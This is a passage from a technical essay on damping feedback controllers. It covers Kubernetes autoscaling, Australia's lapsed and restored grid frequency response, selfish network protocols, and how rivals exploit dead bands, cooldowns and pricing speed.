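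*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the constraint for controllers that take readings at intervals. Their frequencies run only up to half the sampling rate, so the amplification has to fit within that range. If the open loop is stable and the controller halves disturbances over the slowest 40% of the range, it must amplify the rest by an average factor of 2^(0.4/0.6) = 1.6. If it halves them over 80% of the range, the factor is 2^(0.8/0.2) = 16. The designer can choose where the amplification goes, and the best place is a range in which other controllers cause little disturbance.

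The same equations explain why a fast controller makes needless moves. Measurement noise reaches the output through a second function, T, and S + T = 1 at every frequency. Where S is close to zero, T is close to 1, so the output follows the sensor's errors almost completely.

Bode's formula does not cover dead bands and step limits because they are not linear. But *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) proves a similar limit for any controller that uses only past and present readings, as long as the equipment it controls is linear. The paper also shows that advance information about the disturbance relaxes the limit, by an amount that depends on how much information arrives per reading. One bit per reading could at best halve disturbances across the whole frequency range.

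### Kubernetes as a complete set of settings

Kubernetes has an autoscaler that combines several of these limits. Every 15 seconds, it compares a measurement such as processor use with a target and calculates

replicas needed = current replicas × current value / target value, rounded up

where a replica is one running copy of a program. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 replicas running at 90% with a target of 75% become 60. The defaults in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* are:

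| Setting | Default | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | No action within 10% of the target | Changes in response to small fluctuations |
| Waiting window, removing | Uses the highest number calculated in the past 5 minutes | Removing replicas in a brief dip and recreating them moments later |
| Waiting window, adding | None | Nothing; it favours speed |
| Step limit, adding | Every 15 seconds, 4 replicas or 100% of the current number, whichever is more | A huge jump after one extreme reading |
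| Step limit, removing | 100% every 15 seconds | Nothing beyond the owner's minimum |
| New replicas | For 5 minutes, processor readings count only if taken while the replica was ready | Mistaking start-up work for demand |
| Missing readings | Counted as zero when adding and as on target when removing | Large moves based on partial data |

When deciding whether to add replicas, the autoscaler treats those still starting as having zero usage, which keeps it from adding the same capacity twice. The owner sets the minimum and maximum number of replicas. The documented defaults include no random delay.

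With these settings, the autoscaler responds to growth very quickly. A service can go from 1 replica to 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 within a minute of the first step, although each new replica still has to start. The tolerance can leave a large service several replicas short. With 100 replicas at 1.07 times the target, the formula gives 107, but the autoscaler adds none. Since version 1.35, the option for owners to set a narrower tolerance for a single service has been on by default.

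The limits are weakest when the autoscaler removes replicas. If a faulty measurement reads almost zero for more than five minutes, the autoscaler can cut a healthy service to its minimum in one step, much as AWS's automation removed healthy capacity. An owner can prevent this by setting a higher minimum, or give people time to notice by setting a slower step limit. With a limit of 4 replicas or 10% per minute, whichever is more, going from 80 replicas to 10 would take 14 steps and about 13 minutes.

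Kubernetes (2026) keeps the five-minute window in version 1.37. It also lets owners set the minimum number of replicas to zero if the autoscaler uses a metric that exists without replicas, such as queue length. This saves money on idle services, but the first request must wait for a replica to start. Kubernetes does not hold web requests during that wait, so a service that people use directly needs a separate queue or at least one running replica.

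### Ways to buy back speed

Like cooldowns, step limits can be looser in the safe direction, which for an autoscaler usually means adding servers. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, the design document for the step limits, includes a setting that lets a service grow from 1 replica to 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive minutes. The safe direction depends on the system. It was down towards an ordinary price for the fly book's sellers, but it is up for a seller in a price war.

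Knative, software that runs request-driven programs on Kubernetes, bypasses its usual damping when traffic surges. It normally averages traffic over 60 seconds, but when traffic reaches twice what the current replicas can handle, it enters "panic mode" and averages over only 6 seconds. It removes no replicas in this mode, and it returns to normal after traffic has stayed below that threshold for a full 60 seconds.

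A bypass switches off part of the damping when a disturbance is large. Another controller may have caused that disturbance, so the bypass needs its own output bound. Knative's *Configuring scale bounds* gives the default maximum as unlimited, so an owner who uses panic mode should set a limit.

A forecast lets a controller respond before a change arrives, as long as it looks further ahead than the equipment takes to start. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) finds that busy periods at many AI models tend to follow other busy periods, which may help autoscalers anticipate load. Wrong forecasts cause needless actions, which belong in the same count as other needless actions. A forecast based on another controller's past behaviour can fail as soon as that controller's owner changes its rule.

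Many controllers add up past errors and base their output on the total. The total can keep growing after the output reaches its limit, which is called windup. Suppose a controller can run at most 50 servers. It raises its request by 2 servers a minute when there are too few and lowers it by 2 a minute when there are too many. If demand rises to 60 servers for half an hour, the request climbs from 50 to 110. When demand then drops to 40, the request takes another half-hour to fall back to 50 before the controller can remove any servers.

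Anti-windup stops the total from growing while the output is at its limit, or resets it to match the actual output. The controller in the example would then start removing servers within a minute. The Kubernetes formula avoids this kind of windup because it starts each calculation from the actual number of replicas.

Anti-windup cannot remove real work that piles up while a controller's output is held at its limit. In *Cap-and-Track*, a program that sends requests to AI models held its output at the lower limit whenever it lost capacity, and the queue grew to between 8 and 11.5 hours of normal work. Completions then peaked at up to 12 times the usual rate. Downstream systems have to be able to absorb such a peak.

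### Testing before release

An owner can test the combined settings in stages, from recorded data to the live system. The counterparts in these tests follow fixed rules.

| Stage | What to do | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feed old logs to the current and new settings | More needless actions; late answers to known surges |
| Copies | Run 1, 2, 5 and 10 copies together, and more than the owner expects | Swings that last longer with each added copy |
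| Different counterparts | Pair it with rules that copy, undercut, mark up, respond late or never move | A reading that climbs or falls every round; an output stuck at its bound |
| Faults | Freeze, blank or zero the readings; restart everything at once | A large move on bad data; controllers acting in step after the restart |
| Delay and numbers | Lengthen delays and add copies together until swings persist | Swings that persist at less than twice the normal delay |
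| Staged release | Calculate without acting, then control 1%, 10% and 50% of the system | A regular swing; echoes that grow with the share |

Replaying old logs can measure false alarms and detection delay but not loop gain, because the logs contain counterparts' reactions to the old controller. For example, a rival's recorded prices will not move in response to a new pricing rule. The simulated counterparts are therefore necessary to measure loop gain.

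A controller that works well alongside one controller may not work well alongside another. *A Survey and Annotated Bibliography of Workflow Scheduling in Computing Infrastructures* (2020) describes research on autoscalers that share machines with a scheduler, the program that assigns tasks to those machines. If the scheduler cannot interrupt a task, the autoscaler may be unable to release machines that are barely in use.

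Delay and the number of controllers need testing together because both reduce the same stability margin. When each of the download programs sharing a link corrects 30% of the gap, four programs settle if readings are fresh, and two settle if readings are one round old. Four programs with readings one round old do not settle, because the limit for each is then 25%.

A small live trial can mislead for the same reason. If echoes grow in proportion to the share of the system under the new controller, a loop gain of 0.12 at a 10% share becomes 1.2 at full release. The owner should therefore measure the echo at each stage and project it to the next before proceeding. Each stage should include the busiest hour and last longer than the slowest counterpart takes to respond. Rehearsing the return to the old settings while the share is small is also worthwhile, because switching every copy back at once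 is itself a large, synchronised change.

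## Keeping damping in place when owners gain by removing it

Even damping settings that pass every test protect a shared system only while their owners leave them in place. Damping slows an owner's equipment, adds wear or reduces output, while everyone connected to the system benefits from the stability. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and owners acting separately tend to provide too little of it.

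### Why each owner would rather stop

Suppose ten separately owned power plants share a grid. Damping costs each plant 3 units of money a year. Each damped plant steadies the frequency, which is worth 1 unit to every plant, including itself. The table shows one owner's yearly result.

| | All nine others keep damping | Four others keep it | No others keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps damping | 7 | 2 | −2 |
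| Owner removes damping | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The owner is 2 units better off without damping, whatever the others do. If all ten owners remove it for this reason, each ends up with 0 instead of 7. The same conflict arises whenever an owner gives up more for damping than they get back from it, but less than the whole group gains.

Whether an owner keeps the damping can depend on how many plants it owns. A company with four of the ten plants would gain 4 units from damping each one, at a cost of 3, so it would keep the damping. If it sold them to four separate buyers, each buyer would have a reason to remove the damping.

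The decline can also speed up once it starts. When half of the plants stop responding to frequency, the same imbalance moves the frequency about twice as far, so each remaining plant must change its output about twice as much. If wear increases with these output changes, the remaining owners have more to gain by turning off the response than the first owners did.

### How Australia's eastern grid lost its damping

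Owners on Australia's eastern grid have faced this choice since 2001. *Mandatory Primary Frequency Response Rule Change Proposal* (2019), a submission from the grid's operator, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes how the rules changed. Most plants originally had to have governors that responded outside a dead band of at most 0.05 Hz. In 2001, regulators replaced this requirement with markets in which the operator buys reserves every five minutes. A plant then had to respond only if it had sold the relevant reserve, and only once frequency had left its normal range. To save money on reserves, regulators also widened that range from 0.10 to 0.15 Hz either side of the 50 Hz target.

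The cost of reserves fell considerably at first, and for some years frequency was about as steady as before. Most owners had kept their old settings, so the grid still had damping that nobody was required to provide. Owners then gradually changed their settings to match what the markets paid for. AEMO's *Enduring primary frequency response requirements for the NEM* (2021) places the decline in frequency control between 2014 and 2019.

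Owners had other reasons to remove damping besides saving money. The operator measured reserves in a way that rewarded plants for delaying their response until frequency had left the normal range. Owners could also read one clause in the rules as an instruction to ignore frequency unless they had sold a reserve.

In 2018, AEMO surveyed 45 generating systems with about 70% of the grid's capacity. Only 12, with about 15% of capacity, always responded to frequency with consistent settings. Another seven did so unless something such as temperature prevented it, and six responded only when they had sold a reserve. AEMO could not tell how often the other 20 responded, so 12 is a minimum. Because of this uncertainty, the operator no longer knew how the grid would react to a fault.

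AEMO first tried to make up for the missing response with its central controller, which sends new instructions to plants that have sold a reserve called regulation. By mid-2019 AEMO was buying about 70% more regulation than a year earlier, but frequency on the mainland was only about as steady as before. It also retuned the controller to follow frequency more closely. But the controller needs at least four to eight seconds to start sending commands, and the plants then take time to respond. Frequency had often changed by then, so the corrections overshot.

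Two similar accidents suggest that the grid had lost some of its ability to hold frequency steady. In February 2008, Queensland separated from the rest of the grid while sending 1,091 megawatts south. Frequency in New South Wales dropped to 49.55 Hz, and no customers lost power. In August 2018, Queensland separated while sending only 870 megawatts, but frequency in New South Wales dropped to 48.85 Hz, and emergency equipment disconnected 997 megawatts of customers' load. AEMO cautions that conditions differed in other ways, and South Australia also separated in 2018, which made the shortage worse.

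### What the 2020 mandate changed

In March 2020, the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, made response compulsory again, this time outside a dead band of 0.015 Hz. Plants did not have to hold back capacity for it, which kept the cost down. Owners began changing their settings at the end of September, starting with the largest plants.

AEMO measured the effect by comparing each day's standard deviation of frequency with a benchmark from 2009 to 2013, before the decline. The benchmark was 0.032 Hz on the mainland and 0.038 Hz in Tasmania. The table gives the share of days above the benchmark.

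| Period | Mainland | Tasmania |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2020 | 100% | 100% |
| October 2020 | 87% | 84% |
| November 2020 | 3% | 47% |
| December 2020 | 0% | 23% |
| January 2021 | 0% | 16% |
| February 2021 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 to 24 March 2021 | 0% | 4% |

The new settings almost certainly caused most of this improvement. AEMO retuned its central controller again that season, but only on 9 December, after the mainland had already had a month of steady frequency. In a 2018 trial in Tasmania, narrower settings on a few hydro units also improved frequency at once. The evidence is stronger than in Texas, where other changes overlapped with the narrower dead band.

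The restored damping soon proved useful in an emergency. On 24 January 2021, AEMO lost its remote monitoring and control system for about 70 minutes and could not send corrections. Plants automatically reduced their output by up to 1,157 megawatts, more than the reserves AEMO had bought for lowering frequency, the largest of which averaged 322 megawatts. Frequency drifted to the upper edge of the normal range and stayed there, because governors limit a change in frequency but do not reverse it.

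On 25 May 2021, Queensland lost about 3,000 megawatts of generation and separated from the rest of the grid again. Despite the mandate, about 2,300 megawatts of load disconnected and many customers lost power. But the two parts of the grid reconnected automatically in about 15 seconds, compared with 68 minutes in 2018. Grids can reconnect safely only when their frequencies almost match, so steadier frequency on both sides probably helped.

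The one remaining fault is a slow swing in frequency across the whole grid, with each cycle taking about 20 to 25 seconds. These swings existed before the mandate, and nobody fully understands their cause. AEMO's measurements suggest that a typical swing takes roughly 10 to 25 seconds to halve in size, while the grid's standard is less than 10. The swings have stayed small since the mandate, so the added damping seems to limit them without removing their cause.

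Compliance was never complete. AEMO's *Implementation of the National Electricity Amendment (Mandatory Primary Frequency Response) Rule 2020* (2023) counts about 89% of the affected capacity as dealt with by May 2023, but that includes exemptions, future dates and agreements waiting for new software. Plants that had adopted the agreed settings, or already met them, made up about 69%. Most of the rest were wind and solar farms. Many had control software that could not respond to frequency while also following output limits and coping with changes in the weather.

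The 1,680-megawatt, six-unit coal station at Gladstone stayed outside the rule for a different reason. CS Energy, which is responsible for the station's compliance with the market's rules, notified the regulator in November 2021 that it did not comply. A special clause excuses the company if it cannot get the cooperation it needs from the other parties to old agreements on running the station.

Frequency improved anyway because the biggest plants complied first. By July 2021, 85% of the capacity in units above 200 megawatts had complied, compared with 38% in smaller units. A mandate can therefore work without full compliance, although each visible exception gives other owners a reason to ask for one. By May 2023, AEMO had granted 15 of 38 applications for exemption and refused 20. It granted partial relief more often, approving 45 of 47 requests to vary a setting.

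### What the owners pay

Owners had given AEMO economic and technical reasons for limiting their response. *GHD advice for the 2022 Frequency Operating Standard review* (Hyett, 2022) sets out the main costs. Governors wear out machinery as they move it. Wind and solar farms lose energy because they can usually respond only by cutting output. Batteries use up some of the charging cycles their warranties cover.

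Hyett simulated the grid with dead bands of 0.005, 0.015, 0.05 and 0.15 Hz. A wider band saved money for the plants that had to respond, but frequency then moved further and the plants selling regulation had to do more regulating, so total costs in normal operation rose slightly. At 0.015 Hz, total costs were between A$65 million and A$123 million a year, but these are rough estimates extrapolated from six-hour periods.

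The larger benefit of a narrow band comes during major faults, which happen about once a year. Hyett estimates that a wider band of 0.15 Hz could increase the cost of lost supply to customers by A$11.9 million per fault and make a separated region about seven times less likely to reconnect quickly. The narrow band is therefore better for the system, but plant owners bear much of the cost while customers receive much of the benefit.

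AEMO's 2019 proposal included one-off compensation for new equipment and left open whether owners should also receive regular payments. AEMO expected owners to recover their running costs through their electricity prices. That is easier when every competitor has the same cost. A wind farm that loses energy by responding cannot raise its price if the market price depends on a coal plant that loses none.

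### Paying for good behaviour

For years, owners whose plants pushed frequency the wrong way paid for regulation under a system called causer pays, as WattClarity's *Regulation FCAS cost recovery … as distinct from Contingency FCAS costs* explains. Owners of helpful plants avoided the charge but earned nothing for helping.

Since 8 June 2025, plants that worsen frequency deviations have funded payments to plants that help correct them. AEMO (2025) describes this design as zero-sum. The calculation uses readings taken every four seconds. For example, a plant that produces 5 megawatts more than its target helps when frequency is low and does harm when frequency is high. The mandate stays in force alongside the payments.

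In a trial before payments began, batteries and coal plants would have earned 86% of the rewards, according to figures from WattClarity. Retail customers as a group would have paid 49% of the penalties, solar farms 34% and wind farms 17%. According to the same analysis, batteries and coal plants may be able to increase their own reward, because total payments rise with the price of regulation and their bids usually set that price.

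The first results with real money were similar for solar. Renew Economy's *Frequency penalties are costing some solar farms millions* reports that solar farms paid 32% of the penalties between June 2025 and April 2026 but produced only 8.7% of the electricity. Batteries gained most, followed by coal and hydro. A passing cloud can push a solar farm's output away from its target, so the farm may pay even if its owner has done nothing wrong.

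Owners can still influence what they pay. On 3 November 2025, one solar farm in Victoria paid more than A$2 per megawatt-hour, while another in the same part of the state earned about that much and a third paid just under A$1. Julian de Hoog, who wrote the underlying analysis, attributes such differences to forecasting and operating decisions. His company sells solar forecasts, which gives him an interest in that conclusion, but weather alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between nearby farms.

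The amounts are small compared with other income. Frequency-related costs for solar farms averaged A$0.38 per megawatt-hour, or 1.23% of their wholesale revenue. Modo Energy's *Frequency Performance Payments deliver limited value to batteries in the NEM* reports that the payments are worth little to batteries, which earned A$157,000 per megawatt in a year from energy and reserves. The payments may give an owner reason to improve a forecast or adjust a setting, but they are unlikely to pay for a new battery.

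A stronger incentive can also outweigh them. On 18 December 2020, before the scheme existed, the electricity price in two states fell to −A$1,000 per megawatt-hour. Wind and solar farms cut their output by about 1,500 megawatts in 15 minutes to avoid paying to generate, and frequency briefly fell to 49.78 Hz, below the normal range. A charge of around A$0.38 would not have changed their decision.

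The results so far show who gains and who pays, but not whether payments could replace the mandate, because frequency was already steady when the payments began. Relying on payments alone might also concentrate damping in a few cheap providers. A battery with a 1% droop can give the same response as five plants of its size with a 5% droop, but AEMO warns that there is little experience of such aggressive settings on a large scale. The grid would also depend more on each provider working correctly.

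### Network users who do not back off

Owners of programs that share a network can also gain by weakening the damping. Most internet traffic has long used TCP, a set of rules under which a sender speeds up gradually and slows down sharply when the network drops some of its data packets. A sender that slows down less than the others gets a larger share of the link.

Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, asked what would happen if every sender chose how quickly to speed up and how much to slow down purely to maximise its own throughput. They used analysis and simulation to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no sender can gain by changing only its own. With an older version of TCP and simple router queues, the network still worked reasonably well at equilibrium, because senders that pushed too hard lost several packets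 at once and often had to stop and wait, which reduced their own throughput.

A newer version let senders replace lost packets without long pauses. The equilibrium became very inefficient because senders were delayed less by the losses they caused. Engineers who remove a delay or a penalty from a shared system should therefore check whether it was also discouraging selfish behaviour.

The team found that a simple change to routers could restore an efficient equilibrium. The change built on CHOKe, in which the router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from its queue and drops both if they come from the same sender. The chance of a match equals the sender's share of the queue, so a sender with 60% of the queued packets has a 60% chance of a match each time it sends another. The router does not need to keep records on individual senders.

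Wi-Fi has no such queue for devices waiting to transmit. Each device waits a random time before sending, and if two send at once, both transmissions usually fail. Suppose each of ten devices has a 10% chance of sending in any time slot. A device gets through when it sends and the other nine are silent, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9% of slots. If one device stops waiting and sends in every slot, it gets through in 0.9⁹ = 38.7% of them, and the other nine never get through. If a second device does the same, no device gets through.

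In *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues (2005) used game theory to study devices that cheat on Wi-Fi's waiting rules. They found that in a single round, either one cheater takes the whole channel or the network collapses. Collapse can be an equilibrium because devices that already have no access to the channel lose nothing by cheating too.

The result changes when devices interact repeatedly and can punish each other. In the team's protocol, a device that detects another getting more than its share jams some of that device's transmissions until that device waits longer before sending. In simulations, this led selfish devices to share the channel efficiently. But jamming takes up airtime, and it works only if devices can measure each other's throughput correctly. A device that measures incorrectly may jam a neighbour that is taking no more than its share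 and provoke retaliation.

Newer studies suggest that selfish choices do not always end in collapse. In 2016, Google introduced BBR, a method that estimates a link's capacity instead of slowing down at every packet loss. In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) examined measurements in which one BBR sender took about 40% of a link it shared with as many as 16 traditional senders. An equal share among 17 senders would be about 6%.

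The advantage of switching to BBR shrinks as more senders switch. Suppose BBR senders took 40% of the link in total, however many there were. With one BBR sender among 17, it would get 40% and each of the others 3.75%. With seven, each BBR sender would get 5.7% and each of the others 6%, so nobody would have much reason to change. *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, predicting a stable mixture of BBR and CUBIC, the most common traditional method.

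At the ten power plants, by contrast, removing damping brought the same gain however many others had done it. An owner or regulator should therefore find out how the gain from cheating changes as more people cheat. If the gain disappears before many have cheated, the system may settle at a tolerable level without intervention. However, the prediction for BBR assumes that senders care only about throughput, and a new method could change the balance again.

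### What each remedy needs

Enforcing a mandate requires checking what each controller does, and on a grid, ordinary disturbances make this possible. When frequency is 0.1 Hz off target, a 600-megawatt plant with 5% droop and a 0.015 Hz dead band should change its output by about 20 megawatts, if it has room to do so. With a 0.15 Hz dead band it would not respond, so a recording of its output would reveal the setting. AEMO also publishes a register that lists each plant, the date it changed its settings and any exemption, so owners can see whether their competitors have complied.

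The penalty for removing damping, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, must exceed the saving. If an owner saves A$50,000 a year by removing it and inspectors catch one offender in five each year, the penalty has to exceed A$250,000. Inspecting millions of small devices is impractical, so a rule for those is better aimed at manufacturers, as the British rule on charger delays is.

A payment needs to depend on each controller's measured contribution and exceed what the owner saves by removing damping. In the ten-plant example, that saving is 2 units. If every owner who removed damping had to pay 2.5 units to those who kept it, a lone defector would end up with 6.5 units, compared with 7 for complying. If all ten complied, no money would change hands, so low payments may mean the scheme is working and are a poor reason on their own to abolish it.

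Payment rules can also conflict with engineering improvements. In December 2020, AEMO changed how its central controller divided work among plants, and frequency was steadier while the change was active. AEMO reversed the change the following January because it disrupted the data used to allocate the costs of frequency regulation. Designers should test the payment scheme and the controller together, and keep both adjustable.

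A shared system can enforce damping only if everyone's actions pass through a point where users can be told apart. A router, for example, can give each customer a separate queue and serve the queues in turn. A customer who sends too fast then fills only their own queue, and this works whatever software they use. Separating traffic by connection is weaker, because a customer who opens ten connections while three others open one each gets 10/13, or 77%, of the link.

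A grid has no equivalent of the separate queue, because every plant receives the same frequency whether or not it helps keep that frequency steady. The operator can refuse to connect a plant, but it cannot give a worse frequency to an owner who widened a dead band. Grids therefore depend on mandates and payments, while networks can often rely on the router to enforce damping. Online marketplaces are closer to networks, since every price passes through the marketplace's software, which can apply a ceiling or a minimum wait to all sellers.

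## Testing damping against counterparts that learn its rules

Damping makes a controller more predictable, which a competitor can sometimes exploit. The tests described so far used counterparts with fixed rules, so they would not show how damping performs against a rival that learns the controller's limits and adapts to them.

### Why old records mislead

Suppose a seller's program matches every price cut by a rival. Only 10 of the rival's last 100 cuts were smaller than 3%, so the seller adds a 3% dead band and expects to leave about one cut in ten unanswered. But the rival had rarely made small cuts because the program matched them at once and they won no customers. With the dead band in place, a 2.9% cut wins customers for as long as the rival keeps it, so the rival starts making cuts of that size.

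Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected to how economists used statistical models to compare government policies. The models assumed that relationships estimated from past data would hold under a new policy, but those relationships come from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect.

In one of his examples, suppliers notice that their own price has risen but cannot tell at once whether all prices have. They produce more whenever inflation is higher than they expected:

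output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. If the government held inflation at 4% permanently, people would come to expect 4% and the extra output would disappear. A government that relied on records of single years of unexpected inflation could wrongly conclude that permanently higher inflation would keep output higher.

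Lucas accepted that the same models could forecast the next few months well. Similarly, a model fitted to a rival's logs may predict the rival's next price accurately but be useless for choosing between two dead bands.

He also argued that outsiders can predict people's responses to a policy only when those people understand it. This is a reason to test damping against a counterpart that knows the settings. Keeping the settings secret gives little protection. If the edge of a dead band lies between 0 and 8%, a rival can find it to within a tenth of a percentage point in seven trial cuts by halving the range each time.

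### What a rival can do with each limit

A dead band is easiest to exploit if the program compares a rival's new price only with its previous one. The rival can then cut its price by 2.9% ten times and end up 25% cheaper without triggering a response. Comparing the rival's price with the program's own price prevents this drift, although the rival can still stay 2.9% below.

Hysteresis lets a rival remove a competitor cheaply. Suppose a program bids for advertising space, stops when the price passes $10 and resumes only when it falls below $8. A rival can push the price to $10.01 for a moment, then hold it at $8.01 and face no competition from the program. With a single threshold at $10, the rival would have to keep paying more than $10 to keep the program out. The owner can limit the damage by making the program resume after a set time, even if the price is still above $8.

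With a ten-minute cooldown, a rival gains most by cutting its price just after the wait begins, because the cut then goes unanswered for all ten minutes. Randomizing the wait does not prevent this if the average stays at ten minutes, but it helps against a rival that cuts its price at the start and restores it just before the end, because the rival can no longer tell when the wait will end. The program can also look for such temporary cuts in its record of the whole wait instead of checking only the latest price.

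Step limits reveal what a controller will do next. Suppose a program needs 1,000 units but may buy only 100 a minute. Each purchase raises the price by 10 cents, so the full order moves it from $10 to $11. A rival that recognises the first purchase can buy at about $10.10 and sell near $11, making up to 90 cents a unit. This practice, called front-running, also raises the price the program pays. With steps of 500 units, the price would already be $10.50 after the first purchase, so the rival could make at most 50 cents a unit. Larger steps disturb the market more, so the owner may prefer to keep the steps small and vary their size and timing, which makes the first one harder to recognise.

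A fixed price floor has a simpler weakness. A rival that knows a program will never charge less than $20 can charge $19.99 without risking a response. If the floor equals the owner's cost of supplying one more unit, the owner loses only sales that would have made no profit.

Rivals can also trigger a kill threshold deliberately. Unlike traders in the magnet effect, who rush to act before a halt, these rivals want the halt itself. If a trading program shuts down for the day after losing $10,000, a rival that can cause that loss by spending $2,000 can remove a competitor for the rest of the day. A threshold is safer if it depends on something the rival cannot easily influence, such as a mismatch between the orders entering and leaving the owner's system.

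### Random delays and duplicate messages

Some exchanges deliberately delay incoming orders, a practice called a speed bump. A fixed delay on every order leaves the orders in the same sequence, so the fastest trader still wins. A random delay gives slower traders a chance, but it also rewards anyone who sends several copies of the same order.

Suppose the exchange delays each message by a random time between zero and D, with every value equally likely. The chance that all n copies take longer than t is (1 − t/D)ⁿ. Adding up this chance over all times from zero to D gives the expected arrival of the first copy:

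D/(n + 1)

The table uses a maximum delay of 10 milliseconds. Its last column assumes one rival, who sends a single message at the same moment.

| Copies sent | Expected first arrival | Chance of arriving before the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 50% |
| 2 | 3.3 ms | 67% |
| 4 | 2 ms | 80% |
| 9 | 1 ms | 90% |
| 19 | 0.5 ms | 95% |

If the rival also sends nine copies, each trader's chance returns to 50%, and the exchange has 18 messages to process instead of two. If programs competed to get through first to a server that used random delays to spread out its load, they would also send copies, which would add more load than the delays could spread.

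One remedy is to draw a single delay for each participant and apply it to everything that participant sends in the same short interval. Extra copies then arrive together and gain nothing. The exchange must know who owns each account, or participants can get extra draws by opening more accounts.

A charge for each message needs no such check, but it may have to be large. If one rival sends a single message, a trader who sends a second copy raises their chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3. If winning is worth $60, the second copy is worth $10, so only a charge above $10 would deter it. Traders who send only one message pay the same charge. A fixed charge will be too low whenever the prize is unusually large.

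### Processing orders in batches

A more thorough remedy is to make the order of arrival irrelevant. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that financial exchanges hold an auction at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second, instead of handling orders one at a time. All trades in an auction happen at the same price.

Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.05 while somebody's old offer to sell at $10.01 is still open. On an ordinary exchange, the first buyer to reach that offer gains 4 cents a share, so firms spend money to be first. In an auction, several firms that have seen the news bid against each other and the price rises towards $10.05, so the seller receives most of the gain that would otherwise go to the fastest buyer.

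Being slightly faster is also rarely useful. A firm that can react a tenth of a millisecond sooner than another benefits only when news arrives so close to an auction's deadline that the slower firm misses it. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, that happens for about one news event in 1,000.

The Richmond Fed contrasts batching with random delays and with minimum resting times, which require traders to leave orders open for a set period. Under those rules, somebody is still always first. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim say that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at each price. They also point out that continuous trading assumes infinitely fast computers. Their argument for greater stability is a prediction from the market's design, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

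Batching delays orders by an average of 50 milliseconds when auctions are held every 100 milliseconds. If several bids tie at the auction price and the exchange divides the available stock in proportion to bid size, a bidder can gain by asking for more than it wants. If only one exchange adopts batching, it might also lose customers who want to trade immediately.

Batching removes the reward for speed, but it does not lower loop gain either, so it does not stop a runaway. If two trading programs used the booksellers' ratios and each reacted once per auction, a full round would take 0.2 seconds and prices would double in about 0.6 seconds.

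### When one seller can reprice faster

Differences in speed can raise prices even without a runaway. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 units a week, minus one for every dollar of its own price and plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each settles on $10 and earns $100 a week.

Suppose one seller can reprice only once a week and the other can reprice at any time. If the slow seller charges p, the fast seller's most profitable reply is (10 + p)/2. When the slow seller cuts its price by $1, the fast seller cuts by 50 cents, so the slow seller gains only half as many customers as it would if the fast seller kept its price unchanged. The slow seller therefore does best by charging $15, which earns it $112.50. The fast seller replies with $12.50 and earns $156.25.

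Both sellers earn more than they would with equal speeds, and their customers pay more. The cooldown commits the slow seller to staying out of a price war that would take both prices back to $10. The slow seller would also earn less if it bought faster software, so it has no competitive reason to upgrade.

Brown and MacKay (2023) develop this argument in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* and test it on hourly prices they recorded for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings.

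The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than in weeks when the weekly retailer kept its price the same. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more.

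The team then fitted a model of demand to these prices and estimated that average prices were 5.2% higher than if all five retailers had set theirs at the same time. The fastest retailer's profits were an estimated 22% higher, and those of the weekly retailers about 4% higher. These figures depend on several assumptions, including equal costs for all five retailers and market shares estimated from Google searches.

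But speed explains little of the gap between the cheapest and most expensive retailers. In the same model, one of the weekly retailers would still charge 36% more than the fastest if all five priced simultaneously, because more of its customers consider no other online shop. The 5.2% rise in the average price is better evidence that speed affects prices.

This conflicts with the process engineers' advice to run interacting loops at very different speeds. The two-seller example is stable without such a gap. Each seller answers a $1 change with a 50-cent change, so the loop gain is 0.25 and prices settle even if both sellers adjust at the same time.

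A marketplace could remove the difference in speed by applying all price changes at the same set times. Brown and MacKay suggest that regulators could limit how often firms update their prices, or could forbid pricing programs from using rivals' prices. The second rule would end the feedback loop completely while letting sellers respond quickly to changes in demand. But Brown and MacKay note that such measures fit poorly with existing competition law in most countries.

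### Threats that depend on speed

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a fast seller whose program keeps its price high as long as a slower rival does the same, and cuts it quickly if the rival charges less. The rival cares only about its present profits and has no agreement with the fast seller.

In the two-seller example, suppose the fast seller charges $20 as long as the slow seller does too. Each then earns $200 a week. If the slow seller undercuts, its best price is $15, which earns $225 a week until the fast seller reacts. The fast seller then drops to $12.50, and the slow seller's earnings fall to $112.50 a week. Undercutting therefore pays only if the reaction takes more than seven-ninths of the week, or about five and a half days. Even a program that reprices only once a day is fast enough to deter a rival with a weekly cooldown from undercutting.

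The example exaggerates how far prices could rise because it leaves out customers who would stop buying. In Brown and MacKay's more general model, the fast seller can still earn more than its share of the profits from outright collusion, and customers can end up worse off than if the two sellers had colluded.

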